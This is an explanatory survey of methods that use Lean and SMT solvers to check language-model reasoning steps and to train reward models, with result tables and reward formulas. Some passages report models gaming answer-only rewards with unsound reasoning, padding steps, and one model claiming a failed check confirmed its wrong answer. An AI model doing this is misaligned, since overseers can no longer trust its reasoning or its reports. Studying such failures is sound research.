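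Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had Llama 3.1 solve 500 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and ran the solutions through the pipeline. Of the 43,652 steps, 30,809 (about 71%) became well-formed Lean statements. These statements make up a dataset called FormalStep, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 81.2% of them.

Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved ones. These figures imply that the proof search failed on about 14% of the translated steps in solutions with right answers and about 24% of those in solutions with wrong answers. So a failed search is a warning sign, but a mild one. (The gap would be modest even with a perfect checker, because a solution with a wrong answer usually contains many sound steps.)

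Translation errors probably cause many of the failures. GPT-4o-mini compared the formal statements with the original steps and rated 80.9% as good matches and 18.6% as poor ones. A poor translation can also be easy to prove, which is a more dangerous error.

The prover's success rate also varied by subject. It was 72.3% for geometry statements, compared with 81% to 82% for algebra, number theory and combinatorics. The geometry figure understates the subject's difficulty because it leaves out steps that GPT-4o could not translate. Only 873 of the 30,809 statements were about geometry.

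A failed proof is more informative if the pipeline also searches for a disproof. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) searches for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation at the same time. If the solution had given the original price as 30 dollars, the step would be easy to disprove, because a sale price of 14.40 and an original price of 36 satisfy both premises but not the conclusion. The possible results are then "proved", "disproved" and "undecided". *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three results to test translators. But a disproof applies only to the Lean statement. For example, the shirt theorem without `h₁` is easy to disprove, although the step it came from is correct.

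*HERMES* also compares 50 proved steps with 50 undecided ones from solutions to MATH problems. Only one of the proved steps was about geometry, compared with 16 of the undecided ones. The paper links this difference to the contents of Mathlib, which has over 56,000 declarations in algebra and about 5,800 in geometry. Steps therefore often remain undecided because of gaps in the library.

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) start from the case where no proof is available. They ask whether the rest of the formal record covers enough of the solution to justify choosing its answer.

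### From a sequence of outcomes to one score

Because single outcomes are so noisy, *Safe* does not throw out a solution over one unproved step. It passes the whole sequence of outcomes to an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal summary as it goes. If h is the summary after the last step, the score is

$$s_{\text{formal}} = \sigma(W h + b),$$

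where W and b are learned numbers and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The network never sees the solution's words. Its input is a list such as "no check needed, proved, proved, not proved".

The researchers trained the network on solutions, judging each by whether its final answer matched the known one. About 2,000 solutions to 500 problems were generally enough, far fewer than PRM800K contains. But this training reintroduces some of the weakness of an outcome reward, since a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step still counts as a good example. *Safe* checks steps but produces one score per solution, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no precise reward for each step.

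*Safe* then combines this formal score with one from an existing process reward model, which evaluates the prose itself. It averages the model's scores over the steps and multiplies the average by the formal score, with a weight that sets their relative influence. A score near zero from either source therefore lowers the combined score. Multiplying the scores worked better than using a weighted sum or taking the higher or lower of the two.

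Liu and colleagues tested the method on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems from MATH. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution had the right answer. Each method except the one in the first row chose from five solutions per problem.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeekMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 49.1 | 26.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
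| Majority vote | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Formal score alone | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Best process reward model alone | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Best pair of ordinary reward models | 59.6 | 35.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| *Safe*: formal score and process reward model | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| At least one of the five correct | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

The formal score does impressively well alone, given that it uses a four-way label for each step. With Llama 3.1 it matches ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that reads the whole solution. The combined score is the best in every column, but much of its advantage may come from combining two different scorers. Pairing ArmoRM with the best process reward model gives 59.6% for Llama 3.1, so replacing ArmoRM with Lean adds only 0.4 points. The gain is clearer for DeepSeekMath, where Lean adds 2.3 points over the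 best pair without it.

GPT-4o did the translating and is far better at these problems than Llama 3.1, so some of the formal score's value may come from GPT-4o's grasp of the mathematics. When GPT-4o also wrote the solutions, the formal score alone did no better than a majority vote, though there was also less room for improvement.

### The number of model queries

Each translation or proof attempt is a query to a language model. On average, a step in FormalStep took 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts. Liu and colleagues estimate that *Safe* needs four to eight times as many queries as a process reward model. The lower figure applies if the prover stops after eight attempts. At the higher figure, checking five ten-step solutions takes about 400 queries.

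The same computing budget could instead be used to generate more solutions and score them with a method that needs less computation. Liu and colleagues found that devoting more of the budget to checking worked better for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. For Llama 3, whose solutions were poorer, generating more of them could work just as well. They suggest that *Safe* could also supply rewards during training, but consider the computation it requires an obstacle.

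Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, check final answers by translating a problem into Lean once with one candidate answer, then editing the other candidates into the same statement. With eight candidates, this cuts the number of translation calls about fivefold. The method would help little in *Safe*, which checks individual steps, because different solutions to a problem share its premises but rarely their intermediate steps. Feng and Shi do not require a proof because their prover succeeded too rarely on a single attempt. They instead choose the highest-ranked answer whose statement is well formed, which does not show that the answer is right.

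### Checking while the model is still reasoning

*Safe* checks a solution only after it is finished, when a mistake in the second step may already have spoiled everything after it. *HERMES* lets the model pause at a step it identifies as critical and have it checked. A translator writes the step as a Lean statement, a model translates that statement back into English, and the reasoning model compares the result with the original step. If they match, the prover looks for both a proof and a disproof. The system allows four attempts at translation and four at proving. If the step is disproved, the model can revise it. If the result is undecided, the model can continue cautiously or try another approach.

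*HERMES* stores proved steps and retrieves up to three of them as premises for later checks. In the shirt problem, a proof that the sale price is 40% of the original could supply `h₁` to the next step, so the premise would be proved instead of merely asserted by the model.

Ospanov and colleagues also reran *Safe* on newer models. This matters because the models in the original test date from 2024. They tried *Safe* in its original form and with a newer translator and prover, both from the Goedel family of Lean models. On MATH-500 the results were:

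| Method | Qwen3-8B | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 84.8 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Majority vote of five | 87.0 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| Best ordinary reward model, choosing from five | 91.0 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| *Safe*, choosing from five | 89.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| *Safe* with newer translator and prover | 89.4 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| *HERMES*, one solution | 91.2 | 97.2 | 98.4 |

*Safe* no longer outperforms the best ordinary reward model, which matches or beats it in every column. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a majority vote also matches or beats *Safe*. The newer translator and prover add less than a point. Strong models have little room to improve on MATH-500, but the results are similar on HARDMath2, a much harder set. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 30.3% of the HARDMath2 problems with the upgraded *Safe*, 30.8% with the best reward model and 33.6% with *HERMES*.

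This suggests that Lean's verdicts are more useful while the model can still act on them than when they are only used to choose among finished answers. However, *HERMES* evaluates its own method in this comparison and caps every problem at 8,192 tokens. A tight cap may favour a method that catches mistakes early over one that lets the model think for longer.

*HERMES* also uses less computation, because it checks a few steps of one solution instead of every step of five. DeepSeek-V3.2 requested 5.5 checks per problem on MATH and 10.4 on the harder AIME, an American school competition. The model's own reasoning used between a sixth and a quarter as many tokens as the methods that choose among five solutions. With Qwen3-8B, the upgraded *Safe* outperformed *HERMES* when it could choose among 20 or more solutions, but it used about 28 times as many tokens.

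Translation seems to limit accuracy more than proving does. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on HARDMath2 and four proof attempts per step, raising translation attempts from one to four increased accuracy from 16.6% to 30.3%. With four translation attempts, raising proof attempts from one to four increased accuracy from 23.7% to 30.3%.

### Checking whole solutions and training data

Before *Safe*, *Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) used the proof assistant Isabelle to check prose solutions and improve on majority voting. Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, wrote 64 solutions to each problem. For each one, a model wrote a formal statement that the solution's answer was correct, followed by an outline of a proof based on the solution's steps. Isabelle's automatic tools then tried to fill in the details. An attempt failed if the tools could not complete every step, but a solution needed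 only one of its ten attempts to pass. The final answer was the most common one among the verified solutions, or among all 64 if none were verified.

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this raised accuracy from 67.2% to 71.4%, and to 79.4% when GPT-3.5 wrote the formal statements. Removing the outlines lowered accuracy only from 31.9% to 29.2% on number theory and by about one percentage point on algebra, because Isabelle could often prove that an answer was correct without help from the solution. In those cases, the check confirmed the answer without testing the model's reasoning.

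Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, use Lean to check solutions while preparing training data. GPT-4o models write solutions to machine-generated problems, and GPT-4o translates the steps into Lean. A solution counts as verified if all its steps pass and as false if Lean refutes any of them. If the Lean code doesn't run, GPT-4o gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. These retries raised the share of translations that ran from 60% to 87%. Without them, the data would be skewed towards easy problems, whose solutions are easier to translate.

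Leang and colleagues compared the Lean pipeline's verdicts with human labels on 54 successfully translated solutions. The pipeline agreed with the humans on 46, and the language model o1-mini, judging the prose directly, agreed on 35. The sample is small and excludes failed translations, but the result is direct evidence that a Lean pipeline can judge prose better than a language model of the time could.

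The newest of these systems, *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026), returns to checking answers. One model solves a problem, another states the answer as a Lean theorem, and a third tries to prove it, using the prose solution as a plan. When a proof fails, a language model decides whether the fault lies in the mathematics or in the Lean code. A mathematical fault sends the problem back to the first model, while a coding fault goes to the prover. This decision is a guess at the question that *Safe*'s "not proved" leaves open, and a wrong guess leads to another round of work.

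On 93 problems from recent AIME and HMMT competitions, this raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model K2-Horizon from 74% to 100%. Claude Opus 5 solved 92 of them in a single attempt without Lean, so formal checking can add little for the strongest models at this level. Lean's feedback made a larger difference on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. K2-Horizon solved all six with it, but only one when the system made 8 to 16 independent attempts per problem and ignored Lean's messages. On the AIME problems of 2026, the prover typically made about 300 internal calls before it succeeded, and up to 3,000 on the hardest.

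Even then, Leang and colleagues found gaps between some of the written explanations and the formal proofs that Lean had accepted for the Olympiad problems. They added another language model to compare the two and send incomplete explanations back for revision.

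## What happens when models are trained on checked steps?

The systems in the previous section check a model's output without changing the model. Using such checks as training rewards is harder because of the number of queries required. GRPO needs a group of answers to every training problem, and *Safe* can take about 80 queries to check one ten-step solution. Several research teams have avoided this problem by training on logic problems whose premises come with a formal translation. The model then only has to state its own conclusions formally, and an automatic prover can check them in bulk.

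### One structured step

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* describes one such method, PRoSFI. The main problems it uses come from ProverQA, a machine-generated set of logic problems that gives each premise both in English and as a formula. In one problem, Hattie has moral courage (premise h₃), everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles (h₄), and if Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect (h₁). The question is whether "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true or false.

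The model reasons in prose and then lists its steps in a fixed format. After training, its first step on this problem was:

```
"id": "s1",
"dependencies": ["h₃", "h₄"],
"conclusion": "stands_up_for_principles Hattie",
"rule": "Universal Instantiation + Modus Ponens"
```

The fields give an identifier, the premises used, the conclusion and the rule that leads to it. The next step cites h₁ and s1, and concludes that the statement in the question is false. A program turns each step into a small theorem, with the cited premises as assumptions and the conclusion as the goal. Lean's automatic tactics, or a solver such as Z3, then search for a proof, so the model never has to write one. Each step may cite at most four premises or earlier steps. Without a limit, the model could cite every premise at once and leave the whole deduction to the prover.

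The reward depends on both the answer and the steps:

| Reward | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The answer is right and the prover verifies every step |
| 0.3 | The answer is right but at least one step is unverified |
| 0.1 | The format is correct but the answer is wrong |
| 0 | The format is wrong, or the output fails in some other way |

The prover checks single steps, but each answer gets only one score. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem. Two are right and fully verified, four are right but contain an unverified step, and two are wrong. GRPO then produces these advantages:

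| Answer | Answer-only reward | PRoSFI |
|---|---|---|
| Right, every step verified | +0.58 | +1.68 |
| Right, a step unverified | +0.58 | −0.37 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | −0.95 |

An answer-only reward encourages the four flawed answers as strongly as the two sound ones, while PRoSFI discourages the flawed ones. But if none of the eight answers were fully verified, both methods would give the same advantages, because GRPO's normalisation removes the difference between a top score of 1.0 and one of 0.3. The model has to produce a few fully verified answers by itself before it can learn anything from the checks, so it helps that the format is easy to write.

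### Right answers with unsound reasoning

PRoSFI's developers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 769 problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for only the answer and basic formatting. They tested both on the hard problems in ProverQA and on ProverQA-Extra, a set of 128 new problems meant to be even harder. The table also reports judged soundness, the share of responses with a correct answer and reasoning that another language model judged valid.

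| Training | Hard: right answers | Hard: judged soundness | Extra: right answers | Extra: judged soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only reward | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Whole Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model got 46.0% of the hard problems right, with a judged soundness of 9.0%. Training with the answer-only reward doubled its accuracy, but the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about a quarter of its right answers. With PRoSFI, the judge accepted about four-fifths. Accuracy on the hard problems was almost the same with both methods, so the checks affected the model's reasoning far more than its accuracy.

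Under the answer-only reward, the model typically erred by drawing plausible conclusions that didn't follow from the premises. In one problem, it inferred from "Miracle is community-oriented" that Miracle is not self-centred, and from this that Miracle is selfless. In another, it inferred that Alvaro overcame the challenge from the facts that he faced adversity and either stayed motivated or pursued his goals. A reader might miss both errors.

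The middle row of the table shows what happened when the model had to write complete Lean proofs for the same reward. It rarely succeeded, earning the full reward on only 13.8% of the hard problems and 4.4% of the extra ones. The proofs that did compile were usually a single call to an automatic tactic such as `simp`, which had little to do with the prose. Judged soundness rose by 11 points on the hard problems and fell slightly on the extra ones. (The paper's text describes a fall in general, but its table shows this rise.)

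The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and it can make mistakes. The developers checked its verdicts by hand on ten outputs from each of the answer-only and PRoSFI models. They agreed with all ten verdicts on the answer-only model but found the judge slightly too strict on the PRoSFI outputs, where it also rejected reasoning with small slips such as an unnecessary premise or a misnamed rule. Twenty outputs are too few to estimate an error rate, but occasional strictness can't explain a difference as large as 22% versus 76%, and it would count against PRoSFI. The judge evaluates only the written argument, which may not be how the model arrived at its answer.

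Some of the PRoSFI model's improvement may come from its output format. Unlike the answer-only model, it had to list its steps in a structured format, and the experiment included no model that wrote structured steps but was rewarded only for its answer.

PRoSFI also helped on Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who from their statements. The answer-only model and the PRoSFI model both trained on puzzles with three to seven people. On puzzles with eight people, the PRoSFI model got 97.4% right, compared with 94.3% for the answer-only model, and its judged soundness was 80.9%, compared with 47.9%. Judged soundness was at least 21 points higher with PRoSFI at every puzzle size from two to eight people.

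Formal checking, which doesn't rely on a judge reading prose, also found many bad steps in solutions with correct answers. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, used models to translate the steps of model-written solutions into formal code, then ran the code. It disproved 39.3% of the steps in solutions with correct answers and 52.4% in solutions with wrong answers. Translation errors may have inflated both figures.

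### Scoring each step separately

PRoSFI gives sound and flawed steps in a flawed answer the same score. PROOF-R1, the method in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), scores each step separately. It checks steps with an SMT solver, a program of the same kind as Z3. The solver tests whether a step's cited premises and the negation of its conclusion can all be true together. For s1, the premises are that Hattie has moral courage and that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and the negated conclusion is that Hattie does not stand up for hers. These three statements cannot all be true, so the conclusion follows.

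A step may cite only the original premises and conclusions that have already passed. An error therefore invalidates every step that depends on it but does not affect independent lines of reasoning. The first-error rule that Kim and Yun apply to Lean proofs is stricter, since it counts every tactic after the first error as failed.

PROOF-R1 gives a badly formatted step a score of 0 and a step whose conclusion does not follow a score of 0.1. If the conclusion does follow, the step scores 0.3 when the model names the wrong rule or makes no real progress, and 1.0 otherwise. Because some rules are harder to apply than others, PROOF-R1 subtracts from each score the recent average for steps that use the same rule.

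The reward for a right answer goes only to the steps that support it. To find those steps, the program starts at the final conclusion and works backwards through the cited steps. The problem about Hattie also mentions Candy, who would gain community respect by standing up for her principles. A model could validly deduce that if Candy has moral courage, she gains respect. That step would earn a score for validity but no share of the reward for the answer, because the answer doesn't depend on Candy.

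Zhang and colleagues tested both parts by removing one at a time. The table gives the results on the hard ProverQA problems, with accuracy averaged over three attempts. "Valid steps" is the percentage of steps that passed the solver's test.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: valid steps | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without step scores | 37.9 | 40.2 | 90.3 | 82.5 |
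| Without tracing the answer | 41.4 | 44.2 | 89.6 | 93.6 |
| Full PROOF-R1 | 44.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 | 93.6 |

The step scores made the reasoning more valid in both models. Tracing the answer improved validity by more than 14 points in the weaker model but had no effect on validity in the stronger one. The step scores and the tracing both raised accuracy by a few points.

These figures come from a solver, so they avoid the uncertainty of a language-model judge. However, the solver's test is also part of the reward, and one would expect a model to improve on a test it trains on. Comparing PROOF-R1 with other methods is more informative because they include answer-only GRPO and PRoSFI. With Qwen3-8B on all of ProverQA, 96.6% of PROOF-R1's steps were valid, compared with 95.1% for the best of the others. On the stricter test, which also requires the named rule to fit, PROOF-R1 scored 94.4% and the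 best of the others scored 89.3%. Accuracy was already near its ceiling, and two systems that call the model several times per problem did slightly better than PROOF-R1.

The PRoSFI paper reports 93% accuracy on hard problems with Qwen2.5-7B, but when Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison methods with the same base model, none got more than about 40% right. The PRoSFI test left out problems whose answer is "uncertain" and included only 64 of the hard ones, which may explain part of the gap. The gap is too large to attribute the 93% to the method alone.

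What the models learned carried over to other logic problems. After they were trained on ProverQA, their accuracy rose from 80.9% to 94.9% on ProofWriter, a set of problems built from simple facts and rules. On FOLIO, whose problems need some rules absent from the training data, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 90.9%, but the share of valid steps rose from 64.5% to 82.6%.

A model rewarded for valid steps can pad its reasoning by restating earlier conclusions in new words. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) addresses this with SPRING, a method whose solver credits a step only if it is valid, consistent with the reasoning so far and not already implied by earlier accepted deductions. Compared with the best answer-only training, SPRING raised accuracy by up to 15.4 points on ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles, and by up to 11.4 points on AR-LSAT, a set of logic questions from the American law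 school admission test. These are the largest gains among four models, but they suggest that step rewards can improve answers as well as reasoning when problems need long chains of deduction.

### An unproved claim is not a false one

PRoSFI's developers had a good reason to leave out the "uncertain" problems. Finding neither a proof nor a disproof does not establish the right answer, as with the undecided steps in *HERMES*.

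The difference between an unproved claim and a false one matters even when a benchmark has only two answers. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) builds problems from chains of simple rules. In the basic example, Anne is green or blue. Green people and blue people are cold, cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice, so Anne is nice. Without the last rule, that conclusion no longer follows, and the benchmark changes its answer to "false".

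This is closed-world reasoning, which treats whatever cannot be derived as false. It suits a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run. Lean is stricter and requires a proof that Anne is not nice to show that "Anne is nice" is false. The remaining premises don't provide one, since Anne might be nice for a reason they don't mention.

To see how often this matters, Bao and colleagues translated 187 questions into Lean using a fixed set of rules. They then tried to prove the claims that the benchmark labels true and disprove those it labels false.

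| Version of the problem | True claims proved | False claims disproved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 of 29 | 12 of 32 |
| A redundant rule removed | 42 of 42 | none to test |
| An essential rule removed | 22 of 22 | 0 of 20 |
| A contradictory fact added | 12 of 12 | 18 of 30 |
| All | 104 of 105 (99.0%) | 30 of 82 (36.6%) |

The row for an essential rule shows the problem most clearly. Removing the rule makes a claim impossible to derive but gives no grounds to reject it, so Lean could not disprove any of these claims. In the last version, the premises contradict each other. Any statement follows from contradictory premises in classical logic, so a proof there is no evidence for the claim. The benchmark's convention is to stop reasoning when the premises conflict and answer "false" to everything.

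In this experiment, Bao and colleagues only compared Lean's results with the benchmark's labels. They trained the model on rewards from a simpler program, which applies the rules until nothing new follows. If they had rewarded only answers that Lean could prove, a model that always answered correctly would have earned the reward on nearly every true claim but only about a third of the false ones. Training would have pushed the model away from many correct answers. They suggest either adding the closed-world rule to Lean as an explicit assumption or using Lean for true claims and the simpler program for false ones.

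### Separate rewards for true, false and unknown

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps "unknown" as a possible answer but never uses Lean to confirm it. The model considers each claim along three paths, one for the claim being true, one for it being false, and one for the premises not settling it. Each path includes a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" and a short explanation. The paths for true and false can also include a Lean proof. The model gives its final answer after completing all three paths.

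The whole response receives an advantage for its final answer and format. Each path also receives its own advantage, which depends on whether its verdict is right, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether the verdict agrees with the proof and the final answer. The path for "unknown" gets no score for proof. Suppose a claim is true and the model answers "true", but Lean rejects the proof:

| Path | Verdict | Verdict right? | Proof accepted? | Consistent? |
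|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | supported | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False | unsupported | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | unsupported | 1 | no score | 1 |

The path for "true" loses credit because it claimed to have a proof and did not. The path for "false" loses nothing by lacking a proof of a false statement. GRPO compares it with the same path in the model's other answers, and none of those can have a valid proof either unless the premises contradict each other. A token within a path then gets the advantage

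$$A_{\text{token}} = A_{\text{answer}} + \lambda A_{\text{path}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the path's own score. The tokens of the final answer get only the first term.

The placement of these scores mattered. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on six sets of logic problems was 92.7% with the answer reward alone and 93.7% when each path also received its own score. It fell to 90.8% when the researchers spread every path's score over the whole response, and to 72.8% when they swapped the scores for "true" and "false". Similarly, on a smaller scale, Kim and Yun's step scores helped only when placed on the first token of each tactic.

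The full system also lets the model repair rejected proofs at test time, with up to three more attempts after reading Lean's messages. Chen and colleagues measured the contribution of each part:

| Qwen3-8B, average of six problem sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problem in ordinary language | 80.70% |
| Problem translated into Lean | 90.00% |
| Translated, trained with random rewards | 91.94% |
| Translated, trained with an answer reward | 92.70% |
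| Translated, trained with answer and path rewards | 93.67% |
| Translated, repairs but no training | 92.64% |
| Everything | 96.53% |

Giving the model the problem in Lean produced by far the largest gain. Training with random rewards added 1.94 points, compared with 2.70 for the answer reward, so most of the answer reward's gain did not depend on knowing which answers were right. The path rewards added about one point. Training and repairs together did much better than either alone, perhaps because a model that has practised writing Lean proofs can use the messages better.

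VeriLogic beat the strongest competing method on each model, by an average of 1.83 points with Qwen3-8B, 6.39 with Qwen3-4B and 5.00 with Llama-3.1-8B. Its lead on Qwen3-8B depends on the repairs, because without them it scored 93.67%, below the 94.70% of LogicReward, an earlier method. The test problems were also a favourable selection, because Chen and colleagues kept true and false claims only if those claims already had a proof that Lean accepted. They measured final-answer accuracy but not judged soundness, so the results don't show whether the reasoning improved as much as it did with PRoSFI.

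### Using the prover before training

*LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2026) runs the theorem prover before training starts. The prover checks candidate answers step by step, and the results are used to build a dataset of worked examples and pairs of better and worse answers. The model then learns to imitate the examples and to prefer the better answer in each pair. This avoids running a prover during reinforcement learning, but the data come from a fixed set of answers and aren't updated as the model's mistakes change.

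LogicReward has to translate ordinary language, which PRoSFI mostly avoids. Its translation method, called soft unification, is meant to reduce ambiguity in the original wording so that the prover can use more of the steps. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o by 11.6% and o4-mini by 2% on tests of logic and of whether one sentence follows from another. It also improved on mathematics and common-sense questions that were not part of its training.

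The prover's score remained useful when the researchers had no correct answers to compare with, a situation in which an outcome reward cannot work. In an outside comparison by Chen and colleagues, LogicReward beat answer-only GRPO on six problem sets, by 94.7% to 92.7% with Qwen3-8B and by 62.4% to 61.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage is modest, and the training data differed.

### Letting the model read the verdicts

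Cao and colleagues, who found the disproved steps in solutions with correct answers, trained a model to check its own work as it goes. The model writes a step in prose, then a short program that tests the step with Z3 or computer algebra. An interpreter runs the program and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues.

The model first learned this format from 14,117 examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the programs. When a program's output differed slightly from the prediction, a model rewrote the prose to match the output. The researchers discarded examples with larger differences. They then trained the model with GRPO on 3,525 harder problems.

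The paper describes this last stage as penalising logical fallacies, but the reward formula does not include the checker's results. The reward is about three points for a right answer and minus three for a wrong one, adjusted for format, length and the number of programs run. A model is not penalised for ignoring a failed check if it still reaches the right answer. The checks can influence training only by changing what the model writes next.

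The average scores of the 7-billion-parameter model on six tests of logic, mathematics and science were:

| Stage | Prose only | With formal checks |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 36.3 | 49.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 51.9 |

Nearly all of the gain came before reinforcement learning. The prose-only model is a weak comparison, since the standard instruction-tuned version of the same base model scores 43.7. SimpleTIR, which learned to run Python while reasoning but does no formal checking, scores 49.4. It scores far higher than the formally checked model on the AIME mathematics competition (41.0 against 20.8) but lower on the logic tests. So running programs probably explains much of the improvement, while the formal checks seem to help mainly with logic.

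Some evidence suggests that the steps themselves improved during reinforcement learning. The share that a language model classed as "satisfiable" based on the logs rose from 14.7% to 17.0%. Cao and colleagues treat these steps as proved correct, but a solver reports "satisfiable" whenever its formulas can all be true together. To prove that a conclusion follows, the solver must instead find that the premises and the negated conclusion cannot all be true together, as PROOF-R1 requires.

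One failure shows both this confusion and the problem with a reward that ignores the verdict. The model was asked for the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive whole numbers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). It arrived at 81, which isn't a cube, and wrote a program to confirm it. The program's formulas did not match the problem. The program would have printed "PROVED" if they were merely satisfiable, but it printed "DISPROVED". The model then wrote that the check had seemed to show an error but, on closer inspection, had confirmed 81.

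This came from an early version that required a formal verdict after every part of a solution. Models had started writing logical formulas for sums they could have just calculated. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement, letting the model calculate directly and save formal checks for logical steps. Its mathematics scores rose substantially, and its logic scores held up.

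## Can Lean's verdicts train a checker that reads only prose?

The methods in the previous section need a formal version of every step they check, and most written proofs don't have one. LeanPRM, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026, uses Lean only to prepare training data for a process reward model. The model reads a proof in ordinary prose, without a formal translation, and labels each step correct or incorrect. It can work on proofs because it doesn't need a final answer to compare with.

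### Writing every step twice

*Safe* translates prose that another model has already written, and many of its failures probably come from the translation. LeanPRM has one model write the prose and the Lean code together. The researchers started from about 17,800 theorems already stated in Lean, most from two public collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. For each theorem, a Claude model, usually Sonnet 5, wrote one attempt at a proof as a numbered list. Each item pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean line that carries it out. The sentence must describe exactly what its Lean line does, and the sentences alone must read as a complete proof that never mentions Lean.

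The model gets no feedback from Lean while it writes, because with feedback it would repair its mistakes or give up, and the researchers need the mistakes. The researchers never ask the model to make mistakes, so the errors in the data come from real attempts to prove the theorem.

One of these theorems is that for any exponent k of at least 2 and any bound N, some number n larger than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors. The model tried n = 1. Lean accepted the first three steps, which only set up this choice. The fourth step had to show that 1 is larger than N, which is false unless N is zero, and Lean reported an error there. The fifth step showed that 1 divides 1.

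LeanPRM applies the first-error rule that Kim and Yun use for tactics. It labels the first three steps correct and the last two incorrect, although the fifth is true.

### When only the Lean code is wrong

Another attempt set out to prove that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1.

| Step in prose, shortened | Lean | Label by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Write n as d·k | accepted | correct |
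| Replace n by d·k in the goal | accepted | correct |
| Since x − y always divides x^m − y^m, 2^d − 1 divides (2^d)^k − 1^k | error | incorrect |
| Simplify the powers | after the error | incorrect |
| This is the goal | after the error | incorrect |

All five steps are sound. The third failed because its Lean line used a library theorem in a form the installed version of Mathlib did not accept. Training on these labels would teach a checker to reject a good proof.

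To catch such cases, a second model reviews each attempt together with Lean's messages. If Lean accepted the proof, the model checks that the prose and the code state the same mathematics. If Lean rejected it, the model decides whether the fault lies in the mathematics or in the code. It can repair a purely mechanical fault once, such as a missing bracket, and the repair counts only if Lean then accepts the proof. It sorts the remaining failures into ten classes. Six are mathematical, such as an unjustified assumption or a missing case, and four concern the formal code, such as calling an automatic tactic on a goal it cannot close. The researchers dropped every proof whose first failure was in one of the four code classes, including the proof in the table.

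The finished corpus contains 10,634 proofs, 6,370 of them correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 labelled steps. About three-quarters of the NuminaMath proofs are incorrect, compared with 6% of those from Lean-Workbook, so a checker could score well just by recognising where a theorem came from. To prevent this, the training set repeats proofs of the rarer kind within each collection until correct and incorrect proofs are equally common.

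A checker could also learn to look for wording that labels a step as wrong. The researchers removed incorrect proofs whose failing step contains such a label, for example "unjustified" or "invalid", but the filter misses some. The attempt with n = 1 is still in the corpus, even though its fourth sentence includes a statement that it is the weak point of the construction.

### The reward for the checker

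The checker reads a theorem and the numbered sentences, reasons about them, and then gives a label for each step and a verdict on the whole proof. GRPO compares eight such responses to the same proof. Each response earns

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,V,$$

where V is 1 if the verdict on the whole proof is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a proof that contains an error,

$$R_{\text{step}} = R_c \times R_i.$$

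R_c is the share of correct steps that the checker labels correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof without errors, the step score is 1 if the checker labels every step correct and 0 otherwise. A response receives no reward if it is in the wrong format or if its verdict contradicts its labels.

In the paper's example, the fifth of six steps makes an unjustified claim, so steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A checker that flags only step 6 labels all four correct steps properly and catches one of the two incorrect ones. Its step score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, its verdict is right, and its reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The same formula gives these rewards for other responses to that proof:

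| Steps flagged | R_c | R_i | Verdict right? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0.65 |
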